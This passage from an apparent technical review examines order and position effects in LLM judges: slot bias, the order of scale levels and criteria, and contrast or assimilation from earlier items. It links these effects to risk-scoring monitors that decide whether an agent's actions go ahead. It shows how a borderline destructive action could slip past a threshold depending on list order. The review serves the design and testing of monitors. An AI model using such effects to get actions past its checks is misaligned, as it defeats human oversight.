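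Order matters most when two items are close in quality. When Brocai and Becker swapped the order of the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini's verdict stayed the same for 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Shi and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025.

Brocai and Becker argue that changes on close pairs do little harm, using the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. Each item has a strength θ, and item *i* beats item *j* with probability

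P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two items of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, while a strength difference of 3 gives the stronger item a 95% chance. A surprising result between items far apart in strength is strong evidence about their ranking, while any result between near-equals is weak evidence. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings of the texts correlated with the teachers' at 0.68 and 0.69 respectively.

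This argument applies to rankings, which combine many comparisons, but not to a threshold, where a small error in rating either of two near-equal actions could change a decision.

The position a model favours also depends on the overall quality of the options, apart from the gap between them. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the strongest job candidate from résumés and the best colour for a child's room. They sorted the options into four quality tiers and compared options within each tier, in every order. The models favoured the first option when the options were good and the second when they were poor, but they switched at different tiers. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first candidate only in the top tier, while Llama 3 8B did so in the top two.

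With three options, the models again favoured the first when all were good and later ones when quality was lower, although Claude 3 Haiku did not follow this trend on colours. When models favoured a later option, it was often the middle one. At a sampling temperature of 0, which makes a model's answers nearly deterministic, GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle colour in the second-lowest tier. Llama 3 8B split its choices evenly between the first and last colours in one tier and never picked the middle.

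If this pattern carried over to risk, a judge choosing the safest action might favour the first when all the candidates are harmless and a later one when all are dangerous. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test actions and its models are now old and small. GPT-5.4-mini's change in favoured position between school texts and student essays would fit the pattern if the essays count as weaker writing, but the two tasks also used different questions.

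Yin and colleagues show that an order effect between near-equal options can override a real preference, not just break a tie. Suppose a model values option *a* at 5.0 and option *b* at 5.1, and the first slot adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whichever option comes first wins (5.2 to 5.1 for *a*, 5.3 to 5.0 for *b*), so the model looks indifferent. Now add random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value. Option *a* then wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the comparisons, which reveals the model's preference for it.

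The researchers tested this by raising the temperature to 1 and repeating each question. At temperature 0, all three models had picked the same slot at least 98% of the time in every colour tier. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and tier showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. In those cases, the model's consistent choice of slot at temperature 0 had hidden its colour preference, so it would sometimes have picked the less preferred colour.

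### Order effects in stronger models

Many recent models have little overall preference for either slot. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 model judges compare answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings, in both orders. They measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, so a judge that always picked the same slot would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038 and GPT-5.4 0.083. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest score, 0.192. The measure does not show which slot a judge favoured. The researchers had also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

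Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 when given the same prompts again. Repeating a prompt can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first slot gives the same answer every time.

A model that favours neither slot overall can still change its verdict when the order is swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly balanced on MT-Bench but strongly affected by order in a harder task. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments and asked them to pick the sounder plan. One plan in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a planted flaw that typically changed about 2% of the text. Opus 4.6 was right in only one of the two orders on 871 pairs (47%), compared with 14% of pairs for GPT-5.5.

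The strongest models in the test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right 86–88% of the time when each order is counted separately, but right in both orders on only 78–79% of pairs. A pair that a model gets right in only one order counts as half right in the first figure and wrong in the second, so doubling the difference gives the share of such pairs, about one in six. That share is higher than it would be on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had removed many pairs that other models solved easily in both orders.

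When a model was right in only one order, the sound plan usually came first, so the errors tended to favour the first slot. The correct answers mostly reflected sound reasoning rather than luck. The researchers had another model check the written reasoning behind them, and in 92% of Opus 4.6's cases, Opus had identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. It still picked the flawed plan when the order was reversed. In one example, a model criticised a plan for leaving failures out of a calculation in one order and praised the same omission in the other. Order can therefore change how a model weighs a problem it can recognise.

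GPT-6 Astra was much more stable in the tests by Li, Miao and colleagues. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 1.5% of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers, and on 0.9% of the JudgeBench pairs. Its stated confidence was below 90% whenever its verdict changed, so a system could have caught those pairs by sending low-confidence verdicts for a second opinion. That would work less well for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated at least 90% confidence in 52% of the verdicts that changed.

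GPT-6 Astra's low rates come from benchmarks in which one answer is correct or clearly preferred. Order effects can be much larger on matters of taste. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the answers changed 31.4% of verdicts on average and 24.4% for the most stable judge. In *mimeo* (2026), which tested agent skills built from experts' public material, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the question and the experiment. Judges in both studies could call a tie, so some of the changes are between a tie and a win.

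*AgentLens* (2026) used material closer to actions, comparing records of coding agents at work. When it swapped the sides in a comparison between a strong and a weak agent, the difference between them kept the same direction on all five measures. These measures are averages over many records, so individual verdicts may still have changed.

### Why choosing the first item does not mean scoring it higher

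These comparisons do not show that the first action in a list gets a higher or lower risk score than it should.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores that two items would receive without any slot effect, and let b₁ and b₂ be the amounts that the first and second slots add. The judge picks the first item if

s₁ + b₁ > s₂ + b₂

so its choices depend only on the difference b₁ − b₂. A judge that adds 0.2 to the first item makes the same choices as one that subtracts 0.2 from the second. It also makes the same choices as one that adds 1.0 to the first and 0.8 to the second. These judges would make different decisions at a threshold. A judge might also have a habit of naming the first item when it sees no difference, and then neither score needs to change.

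The effect of a position preference also depends on the question's wording. If a model tends to name the first action under either wording, that action will look safer when the question is "Which is safer?" and more dangerous when the question is "Which is more dangerous?"

A forced choice can also turn a tiny difference into a clear winner. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. They also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Answer A won most of the comparisons on 21 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini, though the latter result is compatible with an even split. But the average gap between the two answers' separate scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither model scored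 A significantly higher or lower than B overall.

Yagubyan's interpretation of the 72% as a preference for the first position is doubtful. The design called for a random order in every trial, and answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini, so a judge that favours its own answers would produce the same result. Either way, the judge chose a winner on most questions where the scores showed almost no difference.

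Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each plan separately from 0 to 100. Whether a model picked the sounder plan in a comparison only weakly predicted whether it gave that plan the higher score, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.26 across models.

Position bias can vary with the texts being compared, rather than adding a fixed bonus to one slot. In a control experiment in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), order-sensitive judges called a tie every time they received two identical plain texts. Order affected them only when one of the texts displayed citations. A fixed bonus should have produced a winner even between identical texts, although a judge may call a tie because it recognises the duplicate.

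To find out whether the first slot raises or lowers risk scores, an experimenter would have to get the model to score the same actions in every slot, with random neighbours, and compare the average score for each slot. Forced-choice results can't replace that measurement.

### The levels of the scale

Position can affect a score even when the prompt contains only one item. Many prompts list a description of each level of the scale, and the judge in effect picks one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the levels affects that choice.

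The researchers showed each item with the levels in ten different orders, to separate the effect of a level's position from the effect of its meaning. If "5: excellent" always came last and a judge often picked it, that might simply be because the answers are excellent. Five of the orders were rotations of the normal order (1 2 3 4 5, then 2 3 4 5 1, and so on) and five were rotations of the reverse order, so each level appeared exactly twice in each position. A judge that responds only to the meaning of the levels would then pick each position 20% of the time, even if it gave every item a 4.

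Six open-weight judges rated four sets of texts this way. Two of the sets, 96 stories rated on six criteria and 400 summaries rated on four, also have human ratings. The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last positions on these two sets.

| Judge | Stories: first | Stories: last | Summaries: first | Summaries: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
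| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first level and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All six models received the same prompts, so the differences must come from the models. The larger GPT-OSS model was more even than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model was less even, so a larger model is not always less biased.

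For most judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. For Gemma-3-27B, it was about twice as strong with nine levels as with five. A scale from 0 to 10 with a description for each level would have more levels than any that Xu and colleagues tested.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. On the stories, GPT-OSS-20B became less biased when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, but slightly more biased again at high effort. Changing the temperature had almost no effect, and none of their alternative prompts removed the bias.

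Risk prompts usually list the levels from safest to most dangerous, so a judge that favours the last level would tend to overstate risk, and one that favours the first would tend to understate it. This follows from the selection rates, but Xu and colleagues did not test risk scales. Shuffling the actions or rating them one at a time would not remove this bias, just as it would not remove the effect of a sample answer in the instructions.

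The order of the levels can also change which candidate ranks first. On three of the sets, each prompt had four candidate answers, which the judges scored separately. Xu and colleagues compared the ranking from the ten balanced orders with the ranking from ten runs of the normal order. The top candidate changed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the set. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top candidate on 21–38% of prompts.

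Ties probably explain part of this change. With the order of the levels fixed and the temperature at 0, a judge gives nearly the same whole number each time, so several candidates may share the highest score. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that separate them, so some of the new winners may have been joint winners before. Changing the order of the levels could still change which action an agent runs if it chooses the candidate with the lowest risk score.

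### The order of the criteria

Some prompts ask a judge to score an action on several attributes in one answer, such as its severity, its reversibility and its exposure of private data. The designer may then combine the scores. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) that models show anchoring effects when they judge several attributes together.

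Xu and colleagues measured how much the order of the criteria affects the scores. They had the same six judges score all six criteria for a story, or all four for a summary, in one answer. They rotated the criteria through every position and kept every scale at 1 to 5. They compared each criterion's average score in its highest-scoring position with its average in its lowest-scoring position.

Averaged over the criteria, this gap ranged from 0.21 points for Gemma-3-12B on summaries to 0.53 points for Qwen3.5-9B on the same summaries. The largest gap for a single criterion, also for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries, was 0.80 points, a fifth of the scale's four-point range. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

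A model's bias in one list does not predict its bias in another. GPT-OSS-120B used the five levels nearly equally often, but changing the order of the criteria still shifted one of its average scores for stories by 0.54 points.

These are shifts in average scores, so they are more relevant to a threshold than results from forced choices. Suppose a system blocks any action with a severity of at least 4, and a model rates the same action's severity 3.9 when that criterion comes last and 4.5 when it comes first. The system would then block the action only when severity comes first.

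The experiment does not show whether the position itself causes the shift. When rotation moves a criterion from first to last, the judge also scores the other criteria before it, and those scores may influence the last score. The same problem arises when a model rates a list of actions.

### What causes position preferences?

These language models are transformers, which represent each piece of text as a list of numbers. A process called attention updates that list with information from other parts of the text. Two features of the architecture allow the order of the text to affect the output.

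The first is that attention in these models looks only backwards. Let h₁ and h₂ stand for a model's internal representations of two actions, u for the instructions, and x₁ and x₂ for the actions' texts. Then

h₁ = f(u, x₁) and h₂ = f(u, x₁, x₂)

The model processes the first action before it has any information about the second, so only its representation of the second action can reflect both. Swapping the actions therefore changes both representations. The model can use both actions when it writes its answer, so this asymmetry alone does not determine which one it will favour.

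Position encoding also makes order matter, because it gives the model information about where each piece of text is. In one common version, the strength of attention between two pieces of text depends partly on the distance between them. An action at the end of a list is closer to the answer than one at the start, so the model may use it differently.

A transformer with neither backward-looking attention nor position encoding would treat its prompt as an unordered collection of words, so every effect of order on a model's output must pass through at least one of these features. The claim that they make a model favour a particular slot is an inference, and they could pull in opposite directions. Backward-looking attention lets early text influence everything after it, which could favour the first item, while position encoding that weakens attention with distance could favour the last.

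Another proposal is that models make poor use of the middle of long inputs. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues found that the models they tested answered questions best when the relevant document was near the start or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle. But finding a fact in a long input is a different task from judging a short list of actions. Yin and colleagues distinguish a preference for an option's place in a list from a preference for certain parts of the input. They also found that GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes showed the opposite pattern, favouring the middle option of three.

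Training and the content of the items must also affect which position a model favours, because architecture alone cannot explain why the preference changes. GPT-5.4-mini has the same attention and position encoding whether it compares school texts or student essays, yet it favours the first item in one task and the second in the other.

Researchers have suggested how the content might matter, but have not confirmed it. Yin and colleagues propose that a model compares each option with a standard learned in training and exaggerates the difference, which would favour the first option when all are good and count against it when all are poor. They note that this does not explain the preference for the middle. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading a flawed plan first distorts the model's judgement of the sound one, but say they have no clear explanation.

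Other experiments have ruled out some simpler causes, such as the label "A" or the request for a full ranking, at least for particular models. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among three or four images and favoured the first. When the researchers replaced the letters with arbitrary codes, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, against an expected 27.8%. When they asked for a single choice instead of a ranking, it did so in 44.8%.

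*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested whether Gemma 4 favours the first of two conflicting documents because it copies a repeated phrase. If so, deleting the phrase should have weakened the preference, but under a neutral heading the preference grew. The strength of the position effect varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headings and the amount of text the documents shared, even though the factual disagreement stayed the same. Rewording a prompt's headings may therefore make a measured position preference much weaker or stronger.

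## Do dangerous items earlier in the list make later ones look safer or more dangerous?

Rearranging an item's neighbours caused most of the flips in Xie and Alanwar's lists, possibly because a judge rates each item partly by comparison with the items before it. This could raise or lower the item's score.

Action C in the file server example, deleting the folder "old_builds", scores 6 when the actions around it are neutral. Suppose it comes fourth in two lists, once after three harmless actions (listing files, reading a log, checking disk space) and once after three destructive ones (wiping the disks, deleting all backups, publishing the password file). Contrast would move C's score away from the scores of the earlier items, while assimilation would move it towards them. If the threshold is 6 and each effect shifts the score by one point, an invented figure, the two effects lead to opposite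 decisions in each list.

| Effect | C after three harmless actions | C after three destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, blocked | 6, blocked |
| Contrast | 7, blocked | 5, goes ahead |
| Assimilation | 5, goes ahead | 7, blocked |

The direction of the effect determines where a designer needs to look for missed dangers. Under contrast, a borderline action is most likely to get through when the agent has also proposed something much worse, while under assimilation this is most likely after a run of harmless actions, which is what most agents produce most of the time.

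Published studies appear to disagree about whether dangerous items make later ones look safer or more dangerous. Much of this disagreement disappears once the effect of the earlier items' content is separated from the effect of the verdicts attached to them.

### How people rate items in a series

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for decades. The best-known account is the range-frequency theory that Allen Parducci published in 1965, which Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) describe as a theory of how people rate single items presented in different distributions. It treats a rating as a compromise between two comparisons:

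J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the item's place in the range, (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where s is the item's value. F is its place in the ranking, (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of items and the lowest has rank 1. The weight w is between 0 and 1.

Suppose C's danger is 6, the described ends of the scale (0 and 10) set the range, and w is 0.5. R is then 0.6 in both lists. After three harmless actions, C ranks highest of the four, so F is 1 and J is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, or a rating of 8. After three destructive actions, C ranks lowest, so F is 0 and J is 0.3, or a rating of 3. The theory therefore predicts contrast, with C rated more dangerous after harmless actions than after destructive ones.

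In this form, the theory depends on which items a person considers, not on their order. It explains an order effect only if the rater compares each item mainly with earlier ones. People rating items one at a time have to do this because they haven't seen the later ones. A language model receives the whole list before it answers, but as it processes each item, it can attend only to that item and the text before it.

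People also avoid streaks of identical decisions, as Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported in 2016 for asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In asylum cases, an approval makes the next approval less likely and leads to false denials, according to the summary in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026). The usual explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical outcomes is due to end.

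Range-frequency effects and streak avoidance both make a borderline item look safer after dangerous ones, the first because the rater compares it with the earlier items and the second because the rater reacts to the earlier verdicts. To tell them apart, an experiment has to vary items and verdicts separately, but most experiments on language models vary both together.

### Contrast within a list

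In one of the earliest tests, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMa2, all now old models, to grade passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. Each list ended with four or eight passages that human assessors had graded 2. The models graded these same passages in two lists, once after passages graded 0 and once after passages graded 3. The researchers ran 20 such trials for each of ten queries.

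GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller LLaMa2 gave the final passages lower scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones, at every list length tested. With four passages in each part, GPT-4 showed the effect on nine of the ten queries, and each of the other three models showed it on eight. Scholer and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in human assessors and called it threshold priming.

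The larger LLaMa2 was an exception in longer lists. With four passages followed by eight, the difference was not statistically significant. With eight followed by eight, the model scored the final passages slightly higher after relevant ones, which is assimilation. That reversal only just reached significance (p = 0.049) and appeared in one of twelve combinations of model and length, so it could easily be chance.

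Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) later tried to reduce the effect by assigning the model a personality, because psychologists have linked traits such as openness to weaker biases in people. They wrote instructions for ten personalities, such as "high openness" and "low agreeableness", and tested them on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models with 49 queries. No personality reduced the gap between the two lists in every set-up. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight set-ups on both Llama models but in none on GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was the most consistent across models, reducing the gap in six of eight set-ups on each. The study did not check whether the grades stayed accurate, so a smaller gap does not show that a personality improved the grading. Giving every passage the same grade would also remove the gap.

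More recent models show contrast too, even when they give only yes-or-no verdicts. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave 30 research proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each prompt listed all 30 in a random order, and the model accepted or rejected each in turn. Li and Ding used the same 200 orders for every model.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance. Part of this 6.4-point gap would appear even if earlier verdicts had no influence on later ones. Suppose a judge accepted the same 21 of 30 proposals in any order. After an acceptance, 20 of the other 29 proposals would be acceptable (69.0%), and after a rejection, 21 of 29 would be (72.4%). This 3.4-point gap is the largest that fixed preferences can produce with 30 proposals. The measured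 gap has a 95% interval of 3.9 to 8.9 points, which is entirely above 3.4, so some contrast remains.

Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each proposal:

log-odds of acceptance = θ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + γ + u

θ is the proposal's own quality, and Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and the one before that. γ applies only to the first proposal, and u is a shift shared by the whole list. β₁ was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made a judge less likely to accept the next. Gemini's verdicts depended only on the previous verdict, while Claude's depended on the previous three. The researchers tested the fitted models on 100 new lists. The models' 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies with which one verdict followed another.

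The shared shift u was large. For GPT-5.4-mini, its standard deviation was about 1.1 on the log-odds scale, so a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average list would have a 75% chance in a list one standard deviation more lenient. The chances of acceptance within a list therefore tend to rise or fall together, even though each acceptance slightly lowers the chance of the next. Someone who compared only the overall acceptance rates of different lists could mistake the shared shift for assimilation.

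Neither experiment shows whether the model reacts to the earlier items or to its own earlier verdicts. A proposal that the judge accepts is usually good, so the next one follows both a good proposal and the word "accept".

### A conversation full of "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), the study most often cited for assimilation, tested twelve models in running conversations. The models judged whether 21 pieces of code were ready for production, 21 forum comments were appropriate and 21 meals were healthy, so "yes" always meant approval. Each model judged each item ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after each of several histories of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The answers in a history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The models produced 84,088 replies in total.

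In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from its most common answer in a fresh conversation. Temkit summarises the result as a shift of about five percentage points towards the earlier verdicts, but that summary doesn't match the study's formula and data.

The study's bias score measures the change in the chance of a "no" after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and the change in the chance of a "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories. The three averages were −11.3, −10.1 and +5.3 points, and the five-point figure is their mean. Converting them all into changes in the chance of "yes" gives this result:

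| Earlier answers | Change in the chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +11.3 points |
| Half "yes", half "no" | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +5.3 points |

The models approved more after seeing any kind of history of earlier verdicts, and they approved most after a history of rejections. If they had been copying those verdicts, a run of rejections would have made them stricter. The six-point difference between the mostly-rejection and mostly-approval histories is a contrast effect.

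Other results in the study support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" all ten times in a fresh conversation, but approved it all ten times after a history of ten mostly negative verdicts. On the code questions, Temkit also measured how likely GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B were to begin their answer with "yes". Without a history, the probabilities were 0.13 and 0.14 respectively, and every history tested raised them.

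The contrast was larger for borderline items, where a system most needs a reliable score. In a statistical model that Temkit fitted to the results, the chance of "yes" for these items rose by 21 points after a mostly "no" history, by 16 after a balanced one and by 4 after a mostly "yes" one. The shift also tended to be larger when the language model was more uncertain (correlation 0.47).

Temkit found that "no" histories moved answers 1.5 times as far as "yes" histories did. A general rise in approval combined with a contrast effect would explain this, because the two push in the same direction after "no" and in opposite directions after "yes". The general rise comes mainly from earlier judgements. For the code questions, a balanced history of 50 judgements lowered the chance of "no" by 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 points for Llama 3.2 3B, while 50 trivia questions, such as the capital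 of France, lowered it by 5 and 18 points.

The shift was about the same after 5 turns as after 50. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five turns, so a single earlier judgement might be enough to cause it. Temkit also placed five "no"-heavy turns at the start, at the end or throughout a balanced conversation of 50 turns, and the shift was 36 to 39 points in all three cases. Temkit interprets this as evidence that any five such turns are enough, wherever they appear. But a fully balanced history of that length had shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points, an average of 37.5. The five "no"-heavy turns may have added nothing, so the test cannot show whether their position matters.

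Stronger models were less affected. On Temkit's combined measure, the standardised shift was 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3 4B shifted in the opposite direction from most other models.

About 7% of the replies could not be read as "yes" or "no", often because the model said it depended. Most of these came from Qwen3 30B (28% of its replies) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22%). Temkit recalculated the average effect twice, counting every unreadable reply first in the way that would weaken the effect most and then in the way that would strengthen it most. The standardised shift was 0.03 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, compared with 0.17 in the main analysis. A similar worst case would move the gap between "no" and "yes" histories by about seven points, enough to cancel the average gap of six. But nearly all the unreadable replies would have to lean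 the same way, and such a pattern could not explain the first-word probabilities, which needed no interpretation of the reply. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

The verdicts in Temkit's histories were accurate, so a run of "no" verdicts was also a run of bad code, abusive comments or unhealthy meals. As in the list experiments, the model could have been reacting to the items, the verdicts or both.

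### Earlier facts push away, earlier decisions pull

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, had models decide requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar benefits under written rules. Each request came with three past cases, each with a set of facts and a recorded decision. The researchers could vary these separately, by changing the decisions while keeping the facts, or by changing the facts and leaving the decisions out.

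The requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four tries and denied in others. One was for a refund on a computer game that the customer had bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. The rules guaranteed a refund only for less than two hours of play. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed.

The models tended to follow the decisions recorded in past cases. Changing all three past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna on 65 requests, judged under paraphrased policies from nine real companies and agencies. On policies written for the study, the rate rose by 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In the case of the game, DeepSeek approved none of six tries when the past cases said "deny" and all six when the same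 cases said "approve".

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases had no recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that the request looks weaker beside strong cases. For example, three hours of play stands out more when all the other customers played for less than two.

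This push could be a useful correction if strong cases revealed a real flaw in the request. It should then be concentrated on requests that deserved denial. To check this, the researchers had three people judge 40 of the requests from the written policies alone. The push was 25 points on requests that these people would approve and 23 points on those they would deny. However, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −25 to +24 points, so the check could have detected only a very large difference.

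The balance between the two effects depended on how similar the past cases were to the request. In a separate run, DeepSeek received near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The table combines results from the two runs, and its last column is a rough estimate that assumes the effects can be added together.

| Past cases | Decisions changed from "deny" to "approve" | Facts changed from weak to strong | Sum |
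|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of this request | +42 points | −26 points | +16 points |
| Near-copies of another request | +9 points | −22 points | −13 points |

In an ordinary record, strong cases are approved and weak cases are denied, so both effects act at once. Added together, they seem to produce assimilation when the cases are near-copies and contrast when they are less similar. This would explain why Chen and colleagues, Li and Ding and Temkit all found contrast on balance, since the passages, proposals or comments in their lists and histories were distinct.

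The pattern in refund decisions suggests that a list of varied actions would mostly produce contrast in risk scores. If an agent repeats almost the same command on many folders, however, an early low score could carry over to the rest. This extrapolation may not hold, because the refund prompt presented past cases as a company's records, and a past decision on a nearly identical refund is a legitimate reason to decide the same way. A model might give less weight to scores it has just written itself.

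### Editing the answer halfway through

Xie and Alanwar tested how a model's own scores influence one another within a list. They had a model rate a list of comments or student answers, stopped it just before it scored a target item, and edited the text up to that point. They then read the probability the model gave each possible score. The target item was either thirteenth or last in a list of 25, and each task had 200 targets.

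Some edits replaced the earlier scores with those from a second list but kept the neighbours' texts, while others replaced the texts and kept the scores. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, as a range across the five smaller models on the harm and grading tasks.

| What the researchers edited | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores, replaced with another list's | 7–23% |
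| Neighbours' texts, replaced with another list's | 9–26% |
| Both, from the same other list | 9–22% |
| Earlier scores, shuffled among the neighbours | 5–19% |
| Earlier scores, replaced with those the neighbours received when rated alone | 2–12% |
| Earlier scores, lowered by one level where possible | 8–54% |
| Neighbours' texts, replaced with a dash | 12–41% |

The texts and the scores matter about equally. Lowering the scores by one level changed many more decisions than replacing them with the neighbours' single-item scores, so their particular values matter too.

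The two influences don't simply add up. Replacing both changed fewer decisions than the two separate replacements did in total in all ten combinations of model and task, and fewer than either replacement alone in seven of them.

Opposite pulls, as in the refund experiment, could make the combined change small, but they would still add up. The probabilities show that the influences in these lists do not. Suppose a model gives a comment a 90% chance of being harmful in list A and an 80% chance in list B. These invented figures show what can happen when the texts and scores come from different lists:

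| | Scores from list A | Scores from list B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from list A | 90% | 55% |
| Texts from list B | 50% | 80% |

Switching from list A's texts to list B's lowers the probability by 40 points when the scores are list A's, but raises it by 25 points when they are list B's. The effect of the texts therefore depends on the scores. Rescaling the probabilities can't remove this dependence, because if the texts added a fixed amount on any underlying scale, the switch would move the probability in the same direction with either set of scores.

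In 349 of 3,991 tests, both combinations with matching scores and texts gave probabilities at least 20 points above or below both mixed combinations. Xie and Alanwar calculate that numerical noise could explain only about 60 of these cases. In 95% of the 349, the mixed combinations gave probabilities closer to 50%, so scores that do not match their texts seem to make the model less certain. Replacing only the scores or only the texts therefore introduces a mismatch as well as a new influence, and replacing both removes the mismatch.

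The study reports how many decisions changed but not in which direction, though some changes are large enough to infer it. When the researchers set every earlier score to the lowest level, 62% of Qwen3-4B's harm decisions changed. The model normally flags about 60% of comments when it rates them in lists, so at most about 40% of decisions could have changed from harmless to harmful. At least about 22% must have changed from harmful to harmless, in the same direction as the lowered scores.

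Setting every earlier score to the highest level changed 54% of Gemma-4-E4B's harm decisions. This model normally flags only 31% of comments in lists, so at least 23% of all decisions must have changed from harmless to harmful. These calculations assume that the 200 test comments resembled the full set of 2,000.

In both results, the model's ratings moved toward its own earlier scores. The edits are extreme, and Xie and Alanwar draw no conclusions from them because a model would not give 24 varied comments the same score. A milder edit suggests the same effect. Lowering the earlier grades by one level changed 54% of Granite-3.3-8B's decisions on student answers. The model normally marks 59% of answers correct, so at most 41% could have changed to "correct" and at least 13% must have changed from it. The effect of the neighbours' texts is less clear. Replacing them with a dash changed 41%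 of Gemma-4-E4B's harm decisions, so at least 10% must have changed from harmless to harmful. But the neighbours were a random mix of comments, so this does not show whether a dangerous neighbour's text makes later items look safer or more dangerous. Swapping the texts for those from another list changed too few decisions to show a direction.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The table puts the experiments side by side. "Both" means that the earlier items and their verdicts changed together.

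| Study | Answers | Where the earlier items appeared | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | grades 0–3 | same list | both | contrast, with one exception |
| Li and Ding | accept or reject | same list | both | contrast |
| Temkit | yes or no | earlier turns | both | contrast |
| Yao and colleagues | approve or deny | past cases | facts only | contrast |
| Yao and colleagues | approve or deny | past cases | decisions only | assimilation |
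| Xie and Alanwar | levels of harm, grades | same list | scores only | assimilation where the numbers reveal it |

The type of answer does not explain the difference, because both contrast and assimilation appear with grades and with yes-or-no verdicts. Li and Ding provide the clearest evidence, since they found contrast with yes-or-no verdicts in a single list.

The layout does not explain it either, because Temkit's conversations and the lists both show contrast, and Yao and colleagues found effects in both directions within the same prompt format. A running conversation may still differ from a list in other ways, such as the general rise in approval that Temkit measured.

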